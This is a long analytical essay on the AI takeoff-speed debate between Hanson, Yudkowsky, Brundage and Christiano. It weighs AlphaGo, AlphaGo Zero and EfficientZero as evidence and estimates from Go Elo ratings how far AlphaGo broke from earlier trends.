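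This result depends on each innovation helping only one task. A method that added 100 points on each of 40 tasks at once would raise the average by 40 points, or 20 years of progress. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if large innovations are narrow as well as rare.

He explained why he expected this in *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), interview notes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He thought the human brain has many modules with different structures and uses many of them for each task. The more modules a system has, the less improving any one of them is likely to raise its overall performance. He compared this to Google, whose software gave it a significant advantage in its own industry but only a small one relative to the world economy.

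Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that a few insights might not directly improve performance in many areas, but might instead let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in them. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson expects, even if a small set of learning algorithms had produced all the complexity. In the example, this would be a method that keeps adding points to one task after another. AlphaGo Zero's fairly simple training procedure did something similar within a single game.

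The example also assumes that partial progress is useful. If a system is useless until all its parts work, the whole gain from 100 improvements comes with the last one. A commenter on a later post by Hanson compared this to the first atomic bomb, whose yield went from zero to 22 kilotons after many small advances. Issawiki's page *Lumpiness* makes the same point, that a jump can occur even if every insight behind it is small.

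Hanson had allowed for this in August 2017, when he wrote in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that a system might foom by reaching a large natural threshold instead of through a better design. But a threshold does not by itself put one team far ahead of the others. If every team has the first 99 parts, each is only one part away from the same result. Many small insights could therefore produce a discontinuity in AI capabilities without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

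### October 2017: one more simple tool

In his reply to the AlphaGo Zero essay, Hanson turned from the size of innovations to the number of parts a broad system needs. Computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that far outperform people at particular jobs. Examples include sorting algorithms and linear regression, which makes predictions using basic operations such as inverting a matrix. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind and praised its developers, but doubted it was anywhere near the last one AGI would need.

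He also doubted that simple tools would ever be enough. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of them, and the main difficulty is usually managing the complexity. Hanson argued that architecture matters much less in such systems than having lots of detail. A team that found the last simple tool would still lack the detail, so it would not foom. He accepted that it was hard to refute the opposite view, that a few fairly obvious combinations of good tools could do most of the work in the economy.

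Hanson argues that the best evidence on how complex a strong, broad system must be is the complexity of actual systems of that kind, arguably including the human brain. Until there are artificial examples, researchers can study the strongest and broadest systems they have, even if these fall far short of AGI. AlphaGo Zero was strong but narrow, and both sides of the debate accept that a narrow program can be strong and simple, so it does little to settle how complex a broad one must be.

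One LessWrong commenter called Hanson's reply "very defensive" because it looked only for ways in which the evidence might not apply. The commenter thought AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence for Yudkowsky, even by Hanson's own standard, because earlier game programs had used a complicated combination of parts to capture a game's structure and AlphaGo Zero's design replaced some of that combination. Hanson answered that he was treating it as the difference between having N simple general tools and having N + 1. This does not fully answer the objection, because AlphaGo Zero did more than add a tool. It also showed that a program could do without some of the detail that earlier programs had relied on.

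Another commenter complained that Hanson's position had not changed at all since the original debate. Hanson used an analogy with terrorism to answer the charge that he was ignoring evidence. A big attack is technically evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent or more deadly, but every day without one is slight evidence that they are not. Over the whole period, the two may cancel out.

As an invented example, suppose big AI advances occur in 5% of years on Hanson's view and 20% on Yudkowsky's. A year with a big advance then favours Yudkowsky's view by four to one, and a year without one favours Hanson's by 95 to 80. Eight years without a big advance would almost cancel the evidence from one. Two big advances in successive years would favour Yudkowsky's view by sixteen to one, which is why Hanson later said that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

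The cancellation works only if the other years were quiet. A commenter who counted AlphaGo Zero as "a third or fourth data point" said that neural networks had already brought large gains in image recognition and Atari games. These advances were not independent, because they used much the same technique, but that makes them a bigger problem for Hanson, since a technique that improves many tasks has the generality his argument says is rare. In the same discussion, Hanson denied that this technique gave a bigger advantage over a wider range of tasks than earlier ones had.

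One reader argued that humans never evolved separate brain modules for physics, chemistry or computer science, so a machine that reached human level in one might reach it in all of them at about the same time. Another replied that a toolbox has no special tool for building wardrobes, but has many tools for narrow steps, which people combine differently for different jobs. This is a good reply because it shows that a brain with many specialised parts could still do chemistry without having evolved for it.

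Hanson's preference for detail over architecture had already led him to one poor prediction. In 2008 he thought well of Cyc, which Yudkowsky dismissed. Cyc was a project to build AI by entering a vast number of everyday facts into a database by hand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in their debate, judges Yudkowsky clearly right about Cyc, though it gives Hanson a slightly better record overall. Cyc's failure doesn't show that AI can do without such detail, since a machine might learn it instead.

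### Closed games and facts that are slow to learn

Yudkowsky had already argued in his AlphaGo Zero essay that Hanson's side might have to assume that facts outside a closed game like Go are slow to learn even for a very fast thinker. He noted that human players took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, although they had all the information they needed. The centuries people have spent on other subjects are therefore weak evidence that the facts themselves are hard to get.

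Hanson's October reply did not address this point. But his argument depends on some assumption that detail is slow to learn, because otherwise a system that needs an enormous amount of it could still improve within days. In the 2019 interview, Hanson came close to stating this assumption. He compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code, of which 100 run most of the time. The rest handle rare situations. Evolution found them over a very long time, and he thought no easy learning algorithm would find them outside the environment where they evolved.

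In the LessWrong discussion, one reader suggested that a system like AlphaGo Zero could work up from the rules of particle physics to those of nuclear physics and then chemistry. Another answered that Go is easy to simulate, whereas physicists struggle to simulate even simple systems such as atoms. Knowing the rules is not enough if calculating what follows from them takes too much computation. This supports Hanson's view for tasks that need slow experiments or computationally intensive simulation, but much less for programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer quickly.

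### What would count against Hanson

On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (March 2018) with a test based on citations. Dividing each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year gives almost the same distribution in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be too, and he expected to find no such difference.

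The citation test may not be sensitive enough. Commenters objected that universities produce most citations and that companies keep important work secret. Hanson added that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, so the curve would look the same however large the best advances were. He thought this unlikely, but he also said in 2019 that even mathematics, with its few very powerful results, follows the usual curve. Finding the usual curve in machine learning would therefore do little to support him, though he would have trouble explaining a different one.

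His other tests are more direct. In 2016 he asked for a dataset of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI program have larger and more general gains than other software. In 2019 he suggested that researchers build systems with different architectures, vary the effort put into each, and measure how much the architecture matters. An architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth having but won't put its owner far ahead, while one that makes a system 10 or 100 times better could suddenly give one team a large lead. He said that evidence of an important architectural difference between the brains of humans and other primates would also influence him.

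A reader who leaned towards Hanson's view said that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would also count against it. Hanson later acknowledged in *Foom Update* that recent systems with relatively simple architectures did an impressively wide range of tasks. He changed his view little, because they did almost nothing to improve themselves and the best were not much better than the second and third best. Those are reasons to doubt that one system will take over, but they don't bear on complexity. In 2017 he had asked to see how complex the strongest and broadest systems were, and by that standard the simplicity of these designs is evidence against his view.

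## The case that money, hardware and earlier neglect explain the result

Unlike Hanson, Miles Brundage did not grant that AlphaGo was a large advance by a small team. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published ten days before the match against Lee, he pointed out that 15 to 20 people was a large team for computer Go, and that nobody had worked out how big the advance was after accounting for all the resources DeepMind had put in.

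### Brundage's adjustments for hardware, data and effort

When Brundage wrote, the win over Fan Hui was the only public result. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, had called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage agreed that AlphaGo was stronger than any earlier program, though he noted that Fan had won two of five informal games at a faster pace. But he questioned the comparison with those programs. In *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), he had suggested that a field has several states of the art, depending on the resources available. The best play one programmer can get from a few dozen processors is a separate record from the best play a rich company can get from a large cluster.

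AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks because they do many calculations at once. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The only earlier one he knew of that used GPUs was Facebook's darkforest, which used up to 64. DeepMind's tests suggested that hardware alone could lift AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage thought the fairest comparison would be between AlphaGo and darkforest on equivalent hardware, but nobody had made it.

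DeepMind also had more data and staff. It had gathered its own large collection of KGS games, and Brundage did not know whether rivals had trained on anything similar. One or two people had built darkforest. DeepMind's team included David Silver and Aja Huang, who already knew a great deal about Go programs, and Brundage thought their knowledge had guided the choice of networks and training stages. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari program to Go.

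Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule, judging by reported performance. But that schedule was based on small teams with small computers, and anyone should have expected somewhat faster progress once a large company joined. He wrote that it was not obvious whether AlphaGo had departed from a properly adjusted trend, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends.

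Brundage showed that nobody had established a break from the resource-adjusted trend, which leaves open whether there was one. Adjusting for a team of 15 requires knowing how much a team that size usually adds, and he gave no estimate.

He later applied the same standard to his own forecasts. In early 2017 he gave an 80% chance that the best program's median score on about 50 Atari games would be between 300% and 500% by the end of the year, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional tester 100%. A program called Ape-X reached 434%. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he counted the forecast as correct but added a caveat from Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari programs, who said it would have been wrong if programs were compared at equal computing power. The best score Brundage knew of with resources comparable to 2016 was 223%, up from about 150% the year before, so the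 adjusted gain was about a quarter of the unadjusted one. He could make this comparison because different programs had played the same games with known resources, whereas there was much less evidence of that kind for Go in early 2016.

Brundage still thought AlphaGo was important. He saw it as a sign that reinforcement learning with neural networks keeps improving with more hardware and data. It also suggested to him that a problem many people considered hard may be solved once enough experts work on it. Like Yudkowsky, he suspected that human players occupy a fairly narrow range of possible skill. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, he wrote, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single leap because the hardware would have been so much better. This argument supports the possibility of sudden jumps, even though Brundage was trying to show that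 AlphaGo's was less surprising.

His view on generality was closer to Hanson's. He considered AlphaGo progress in general methods for building narrow systems, but saw no equivalent success yet in general methods for building general systems.

Brundage also said in advance that he would be more impressed if self-play was enough without human games. AlphaGo Zero met that condition 20 months later. The supply of human games therefore no longer explains why DeepMind could reach such a high level, although it may have helped DeepMind get there sooner. The hardware and the staff remain as explanations.

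Yudkowsky's account of sudden jumps already included extra researchers and computing power, so Brundage's adjustments are more relevant to how much DeepMind discovered than to whether capability can rise suddenly. AlphaGo's value as evidence about advanced AI also depends on whether anyone could make a similar leap in a field where everyone is already spending heavily.

### Christiano's argument from neglect

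In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) expects a slow AI takeoff, meaning that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects this mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version earlier. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth somebody's while to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform it. This reasoning assumes that investors see the opportunity coming, and Christiano expects them to.

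Nobody had much reason to invest in Go. When Christiano discussed AlphaGo with Yudkowsky in September 2021, he said that a jump like AlphaGo's is what happens when the record passes from an individual programmer to a large laboratory. He estimated that the jump amounted to a few years of progress. He said he would measure the pace of progress in Go by how Elo ratings rose with time or research spending, and he guessed that a curve adjusted for the change in spending would roughly fit AlphaGo.

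Christiano later stated the general argument as two tendencies, not laws. When many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, giant jumps are surprising and do not account for most of the progress. When a problem is worth a lot of money, many people usually work on it.

A hypothetical example shows how much effort could explain. Suppose one programmer has been improving a Go program alone, and a company then puts 16 equally good people on it for 18 months. If the work divides perfectly, their 24 person-years take the program as far as the lone programmer would have taken it in 24 years, which puts it 22.5 years ahead of schedule. If the same 16 people instead joined a field of 1,000, their 24 person-years would equal about nine days of the field's work, too little to noticeably change its progress.

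Real teams lose time to coordination, and Go had several programming teams before DeepMind's, so the true effect must be smaller than in the example. But the example shows that extra effort could easily produce a jump of a few years. Extra effort could also produce a much larger jump. That is a weakness of the argument, because unless someone says beforehand how progress depends on effort, neglect can explain almost any jump in a small field.

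Brundage's own essay contains the best sign that effort was not the whole explanation. In 2015, darkforest, which had only one or two people working on it, rose two or three amateur dan ranks within a few months as they combined neural networks with tree search. A new method was therefore producing gains before anyone outside DeepMind had a team as large as DeepMind's. Christiano can answer that we should expect large gains from little work in a neglected field. That is fair, but the explanation then depends on how much easy progress was available in Go as well as on how many people DeepMind hired.

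### Whether AlphaGo should have surprised Christiano

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view, like Hanson's, had already failed. In September 2021 he wrote that people who accept such arguments are surprised by AlphaGo, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano found this frustrating. He called AlphaGo "very unsurprising" and said GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's. He added that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless both stated their predictions in advance.

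Yudkowsky agreed that people should state predictions, but objected that Christiano had not publicly forecast GPT-3 either. On board games, Christiano admitted that he did not know in much detail what had happened and should not get much credit for explaining it afterwards. Yudkowsky had lost a bet on AlphaGo, so neither can count AlphaGo as a successful forecast.

Yudkowsky's better objection concerned how to count investment. In 2016, companies were spending billions on better software in general, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was building anything like AlphaGo. Several small groups were writing game programs for prestige, but they left plenty of room for improvement. Yudkowsky thought this was normal, since the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor were also odd prototypes built at the edge of large fields while most of the money was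 going elsewhere. Similarly, companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI but very little of it on the approach that leads to AGI. Someone could then spend a billion dollars on that approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

In the invented example, the newcomers' effect depends on how many of the 1,000 researchers work on the method that turns out to be important. If only one does, 16 newcomers can again do as much work in 18 months as that person would do in 24 years.

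Christiano replied that overall investment in better software doesn't show how hard it is to make progress at Go, because very little of it went into Go. He expects the important methods for AGI to be much the same as those people already use for profitable work, so a neglected approach is unlikely to suddenly matter more than all the others. He also argued that if a small project could unexpectedly produce a world-changing AI, small projects should sometimes unexpectedly produce businesses worth $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky disagreed because regulation and slow adoption can keep a powerful technology from earning much, whereas an AI able to take over the world would not need anyone's permission.

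Christiano's reply about Go is convincing. His claim about AGI is a forecast of where money will go, which AlphaGo's victory can't confirm. When Yudkowsky asked whether his view depended on AGI coming from mainstream AI research, Christiano agreed that it did.

### Drawing the trend afterwards

Another objection to the gradualist case, made by Yudkowsky, is that somebody will always be able to draw a straight line in hindsight, after learning which graph to draw. His own view that a trend may continue or break was therefore about graphs that run into the future. A remark on Scott Alexander's blog made the same complaint about AlphaGo, that one can dismiss it as continuing a trend in Elo ratings which one has just drawn through the earlier Monte Carlo programs.

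A commenter there was willing to believe that AlphaGo's strength had risen smoothly inside DeepMind's London office between 2014 and 2018. But that period covered only four of computer Go's 54 years, and nobody outside the team could see a graph of the progress. The commenter thought that one could always find some measure, group or period that gave a straight line, and that this made Christiano's perspective useless.

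Christiano responded in late 2021 by offering to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, and he proposed several kinds of question. Someone who expects most trends to continue should give better odds, over many questions, than someone who expects more of them to break. Christiano thought that if Yudkowsky could not say beforehand where they disagreed, he should not claim afterwards that events had proved him right. Yudkowsky found it hard to identify disagreements beforehand because he expected that, for most of the time before AGI, both of them would extrapolate trends for as long as the trends held, and so make similar predictions.

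The charge of hindsight applies more to some Go trends than to others. Programmers and players were following KGS ranks years before AlphaGo, and at least one person had extrapolated progress in computer Go in 2011, so comparing AlphaGo with that record does not depend on a trend line drawn afterwards. Before the match, however, nobody seems to have published a curve relating playing strength to research spending, and Christiano was guessing at its shape in 2021. He may have guessed correctly, but a curve fitted to AlphaGo afterwards can't also be evidence that AlphaGo was predictable.

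### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in a field with real investment. A new program, EfficientZero, had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games without being told the rules, had trained on 200 million frames, though it seemed to reach a higher level. Yudkowsky wrote that, if true, this was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to current AI, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero and he considered this line of research the closest to AGI.

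The two frame counts differ by a factor of 2,000, but they are for different levels of play. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that EfficientZero's average score on the 100,000-frame test was 2.7 times the previous best and its median score 2.8 times. Yudkowsky replied that the right measure was how many frames the older methods would need to match EfficientZero's scores. The writer Gwern Branwen extended a graph in the paper and estimated that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames as EfficientZero.

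Christiano thought a fourfold improvement was unremarkable. He roughly guessed that the field had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and now fourfold again. A program from a small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so few frames. Combining that program's way of predicting the game with MuZero's tree search was an obvious step, but it took a lot of work to implement. Christiano also thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind did not care much about the test.

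Yudkowsky objected that every jump could then be blamed on neglect. If nobody had worked hard for two years on learning from few frames, perhaps nobody would have worked hard on the last step before AGI either. Christiano answered that a jump on a measure becomes gradually less likely as more people work directly on improving it. If DeepMind had tried as hard as EfficientZero's developers and failed, he said, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress. Big progress would then have been evidence against his view, but would not have refuted it.

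More information soon favoured Christiano. DeepMind published similar results within days, and its paper barely mentioned how quickly the program learned Atari games. A DeepMind employee told Beth Barnes, another participant in the discussion, that the company had tried the main technique before it focused on using data efficiently, found no benefit and then ignored it for a while. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked why a fourfold gain should trouble Christiano. Yudkowsky agreed that fourfold over two years was a normal rate of software improvement and said he should have said more clearly that he had first expected a gain of ten to a hundred times. Later that month he conceded the point to Christiano.

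Yudkowsky did not concede the larger argument. He argued that even if progress is sometimes very jumpy, it will look steady in most weeks, so gradualists should expect to win small points often and lose larger ones every year or two. That is reasonable, but it means only a long record of predictions can decide between the two views. EfficientZero still counts against his judgement in one respect, because he mistook an ordinary advance for a decisive one before anyone had measured it.

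### What the argument predicts for heavily funded AI

If Christiano is right, AI progress should become less prone to jumps as investment grows. In 2021 he put annual research spending at roughly $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he expected trillions before AI transforms the world. Individual projects would still have sudden successes, but the best systems would rarely improve suddenly, because their developers would already have made the easy improvements. AI would generate large revenues and speed up AI research well before it could take over that research entirely.

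Progress could still be very fast on Christiano's view. In one sequence he described, AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later and again three months after that. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, since that would repeat on a much larger scale what DeepMind did to Go. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

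He said he would be surprised if someone spent $1 billion on research and then earned $100 billion a year from it, or if a clever idea from an uncrowded field produced a major AI application. Either event would be strong evidence against his view. The evidence would be stronger the closer the event came to AI that could transform the world, and near that point a single example could refute him.

The argument is harder to test before then, because "crowded" has no fixed threshold. Christiano estimated that even language models in 2021 received three or four orders of magnitude less investment than the semiconductor industry. He thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate, and said he would have to study the economics to know how surprised to be. A critic could reasonably complain that almost any jump before AGI could be dismissed as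 having happened in a field too small to count. The remedy is to record a field's staff and funding before a jump happens, and to state in advance how large a jump would be surprising at that level.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to such a test with mathematics. In late 2021 Christiano gave less than a 4% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by at least four to one. Christiano could not attribute his error to neglect alone, because he had already allowed for easy gains and for spending to rise by a few orders of magnitude. But automated theorem proving was a small field at the time, so the result is better evidence of how far he underestimated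 the pace there than of whether jumps happen in crowded fields.

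## Whether playing strength broke from its earlier trend

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of trend, and Christiano guessed a few years. Neither calculated the figure from ratings. Enough ratings survive to attempt the calculation, but the result depends heavily on which earlier years are used to define the trend.

### Poor data before 2006

Early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings. For much of this period, Katja Grace (2013) had to base her estimates in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* on what people in the field remembered or believed. One of her two sources was David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go. He warned that data from before programs played on KGS were poor.

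The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, provides firmer evidence. Each year's winning program played strong trainees, mostly in their early teens and about 6 dan, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. Measured by the smallest handicap at which a program had won, programs improved by slightly less than one stone a year on average, but unevenly. That handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three-year stretch.

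computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* covers 1989 to 2017 and uses well-publicised games between leading programs and humans of known rank. Each game gives only a rough limit. In 1997, for example, three Taiwanese trainees gave the program Handtalk 11 stones each. One won and two lost, so Handtalk was probably somewhere around 6 kyu.

The site puts all the games on one scale by counting one amateur rank as one stone and one professional rank as a third of a stone. It treats a 1-dan professional as equal to an amateur of 6⅓ dan and values an n-stone handicap at n − ½ stones. The site acknowledges that it treats nearly all national and online rating systems alike in its graph, although they differ considerably, and that the "leading" program in a match may have been a rank or so weaker than the best of its day. It also notes that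 the hardware varies, from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

A trend for the 1990s is therefore accurate to within a few stones at best. Grace's figure of about one stone a year over three decades is still useful, because an error of a few stones matters little over such a long period.

### Monte Carlo search, 6 dan and a stall

Go programs gained little from faster processors between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info, because they had no good way to use the extra speed. Monte Carlo tree search changed that in 2006. GnuGo, which used the older methods, reached 5 kyu on the KGS server. By August 2010 Zen was holding 3 dan there, seven ranks higher. The new method produced this gain over several years, at nearly two ranks a year, roughly double the usual pace.

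Zen and Crazy Stone continued to rise in rank. In the 2011 forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma reported that Crazy Stone had reached 5 dan for a few days before dropping back to 4, and that Zen seemed to be holding the rank. The date of a milestone depends on the time limit. A version of Zen playing at 15 seconds a move reached 5 dan in June 2011, and one playing slower games reached it in January 2012. Both dates come from the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, which began in March 2012 when a program reached 6 dan. One participant remarked that many people had expected programs to enter the dan ranks and then stall, "but it just hasn't happened".

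In late 2015, 6 dan was still the highest KGS rank that either Zen or Crazy Stone had reached. A KGS rank is a fairly wide band, so the programs may have improved within it, but by less than a full rank in three and a half years. Handicap games against professionals also suggest little improvement. Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya in 2012 and Crazy Stone's over Ishida in 2013 both correspond to about 5½ dan on computer-go.info's scale.

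Programmers began to consider deep neural networks for Go in late 2014, and a year later programs using them were appearing on KGS. Facebook's darkforest climbed rapidly and seems to have caught up with the older programs without clearly passing them. In the *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2016), it lost to a version of Zen by running out of time in a won position, and to another program, DolBaram, in a position that was probably lost. An experimental version of Zen, Zen19X, was also playing in January 2016. Brundage, who had noticed the slowdown, saw another burst of progress in the weeks before DeepMind's announcement.

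### The jump in years

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the *Nature* paper that announced AlphaGo, gives the ratings needed for the calculation. DeepMind ran a tournament among programs at five seconds a move and fitted Elo ratings to the results. GnuGo was rated 431, Pachi 1298, Zen 1888 and Crazy Stone 1929. AlphaGo was rated 2890 on a single machine and 3140 in the distributed version that beat Fan Hui.

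To express the jump in years of earlier progress, subtract the rating expected on the old trend from the new rating, then divide by the old yearly gain. DeepMind treats 230 points as roughly one amateur rank on KGS. If programs had been gaining one rank a year, and Crazy Stone's rating of 1929 was on trend for October 2015, the distributed version of AlphaGo was 1,211 points ahead of the trend, or about 5.3 years.

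Other trends are just as easy to draw, and the table gives four, each for both versions of AlphaGo. The last two columns add a hypothetical 7-dan program in January 2016, rated 2159 points and ranked one dan above Crazy Stone. Neither darkforest nor Zen19X took part in DeepMind's tournament, so their ratings on this scale are unknown.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Jump, single machine | Jump, distributed | Single machine, with 7-dan program | Distributed, with 7-dan program |
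|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rank a year, continued from 6 dan in March 2012 | 230 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| One rank a year, counted from Crazy Stone in 2015 | 230 | 4.2 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Average since 2006, from GnuGo to Crazy Stone | 166 | 5.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Pace of the stall, 2012 to 2015 | at most 64 | at least 15 years | at least 19 years | 12 years | 16 years |

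The first row assumes that the stall was a temporary delay. If 6 dan in March 2012 is worth 1929 points, another 3.6 years at the old pace gives 2757, which puts AlphaGo barely above the trend line. This is the closest of the four to AI Impacts' own procedure, which allows for a field catching up after a delay. It also somewhat favors the gradualists, because Crazy Stone had probably improved a little between 2012 and 2015.

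The last row is instead based on the assumption that the stall would continue. A gain of less than one rank in 3.6 years is less than 64 points a year, and at that rate any large improvement will look like decades of progress. Three and a half years is a short basis for a trend, particularly since the Ing record shows a three-year pause followed by further gains.

The two middle rows seem the most reasonable, and they put AlphaGo about four to seven years ahead of the earlier trend. Yudkowsky's figure of a decade holds only if the stall is used as the baseline.

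Adding a 7-dan program lowers the middle estimates by a year or two. Whether to include one is debatable, because the January programs appeared after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015. A measure of AlphaGo's lead over the record on the day of that match should exclude them. But these programs were improving before DeepMind published its method, so they are good evidence of how computer Go was progressing without AlphaGo.

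### Errors in the ratings

The figures in the table are less exact than they look. AlphaGo beat Crazy Stone too consistently for their games to measure the gap, so DeepMind used weakened versions of AlphaGo as intermediate opponents. A version without the value network beat Crazy Stone in 98% of games and lost to the full single-machine version in 95%. In the fitted ratings, these results correspond to gaps of 487 and 474 points, which put the full single-machine version 961 points above Crazy Stone.

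Adding gaps in this way works only if a program that gains strength against one opponent gains as much against others. This often isn't true of related programs, because a small improvement can let a program win nearly every game against an almost identical predecessor but help it much less against other opponents. Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, is an extreme case. Its self-play rating had reached about 16,000 by 2020. In the forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* (2020), a participant called moha said that such a rating could keep climbing long after the program had stopped improving.

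DeepMind's handicap games provide a check. The single-machine AlphaGo also gave Crazy Stone and Zen four-stone handicaps, each worth three free moves under the rules DeepMind used. The fitted ratings predicted that AlphaGo would win 89% of these games against Crazy Stone and 94% against Zen. It won 77% and 86%, so the ratings exaggerated its advantage in these games. Three free moves are worth about three ranks, and a 77% win rate is worth nearly one more, so the single-machine version was about four ranks above Crazy Stone. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single machine, which adds almost another rank. At a rank a year, the total is again four or five years of progress, and this estimate depends much less on the chain of weakened versions.

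The Elo gap between ranks also widens as players get stronger. Another participant in the Leela Zero thread, gennan, estimated from the European Go Federation's historical results that a rank is about 50 points wide around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan. Stronger players are more consistent, so the same advantage in stones wins them more games. The *Nature* ratings show the same pattern, with each free move worth about 153 points to Pachi, a 2-dan program, and about 199 to the stronger Crazy Stone.

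This affects the yearly gain. Crazy Stone was four ranks above Pachi on KGS but only 631 points above it in the tournament, or 158 points a rank. If a gain of one rank a year is counted as 158 points, the second row of the table rises from 4.2 and 5.3 years to 6.1 and 7.7. These figures are too high, because they divide a gap among very strong programs, where a rank covers many points, by a yearly gain measured among weaker programs, where a rank covers fewer. Counting in ranks is therefore safer.

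The scales differ most in where they place humans relative to programs. DeepMind anchored its scale by giving Fan Hui his published rating of 2908, which is 979 points, or more than four ranks, above Crazy Stone. Computer-go.info's scale rates a 2-dan professional like Fan at 6⅔ amateur dan, only about one rank above the best programs of 2012 to 2015. AlphaGo won eight of its ten formal and informal games against Fan, which suggests it was about one rank stronger than he was. On this scale, AlphaGo was therefore only about two ranks above earlier programs, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

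Both figures are uncertain. The site's conversion between professional and amateur ranks is an assumption, and a handful of handicap games against elderly professionals is weak evidence of Zen's rank. Ten games against one person are not much better, since they are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 50% to 95%. When Aja Huang announced the *Nature* paper on a mailing list for Go programmers, Zen's author, who goes by Yamato, asked whether AlphaGo would play on KGS and added, "It must be a 9d!" That guess falls between the two figures and would put AlphaGo three ranks above the old record, but it may be a minimum because KGS has no rank higher than 9 dan.

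The estimates in ranks range from about two to five. At Grace's long-run pace of one stone a year, AlphaGo in October 2015 was therefore two to five years ahead of the programs then playing in public.

DeepMind did not publish ratings for the versions it built on the way to October 2015, but the weakened versions hint at how progress inside the company might have looked. The version without a value network scored 2416, about halfway between Crazy Stone and the full program on one machine. If DeepMind had released something like it a few months earlier, the public record would show two jumps of about two years' progress each instead of one of four.

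### Ratings of the later versions

The versions after October 2015 are better documented. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated four of them in a new tournament, again at five seconds a move.

| Version | Elo rating | Gain over previous version | Gain in handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3144 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3739 | 595 | 3 |
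| AlphaGo Master | 4858 | 1,119 | 3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 5185 | 327 | not given |

AlphaGo Fan's rating of 3144 is almost the same as the 3140 in the earlier paper, so the two sets of ratings are at least roughly comparable. Fan ran on 176 GPUs and Lee on 48 TPUs, while Master and Zero each ran on a single machine with four TPUs.

AlphaGo gained 1,714 Elo points in the 15 months between the Fan match and Master's online games, about six times the old pace of 230 a year. It also gained six stones, nearly five times the old pace of one a year. Master's gain over Lee looks almost twice as large as Lee's gain over Fan in Elo, but DeepMind put both at three stones. A stone was therefore worth about 198 points between Fan and Lee and 373 between Lee and Master. Much of the apparent acceleration is probably due to the Elo scale, either because a stone decides more games between stronger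 players or because games between related programs exaggerate the gaps in strength.

By any count, AlphaGo's second and third versions kept improving several times faster than Go programs had before. Taken alone, the October 2015 result was a jump of a few years' progress, but five months later, in March 2016, AlphaGo was another three stones stronger. The public record for 2015 and 2016 is therefore better described as a period of much faster progress than as one isolated step. Under AI Impacts' rule about successive fast steps, Master might not count as a discontinuity at all, even though it made the largest gain in Elo.

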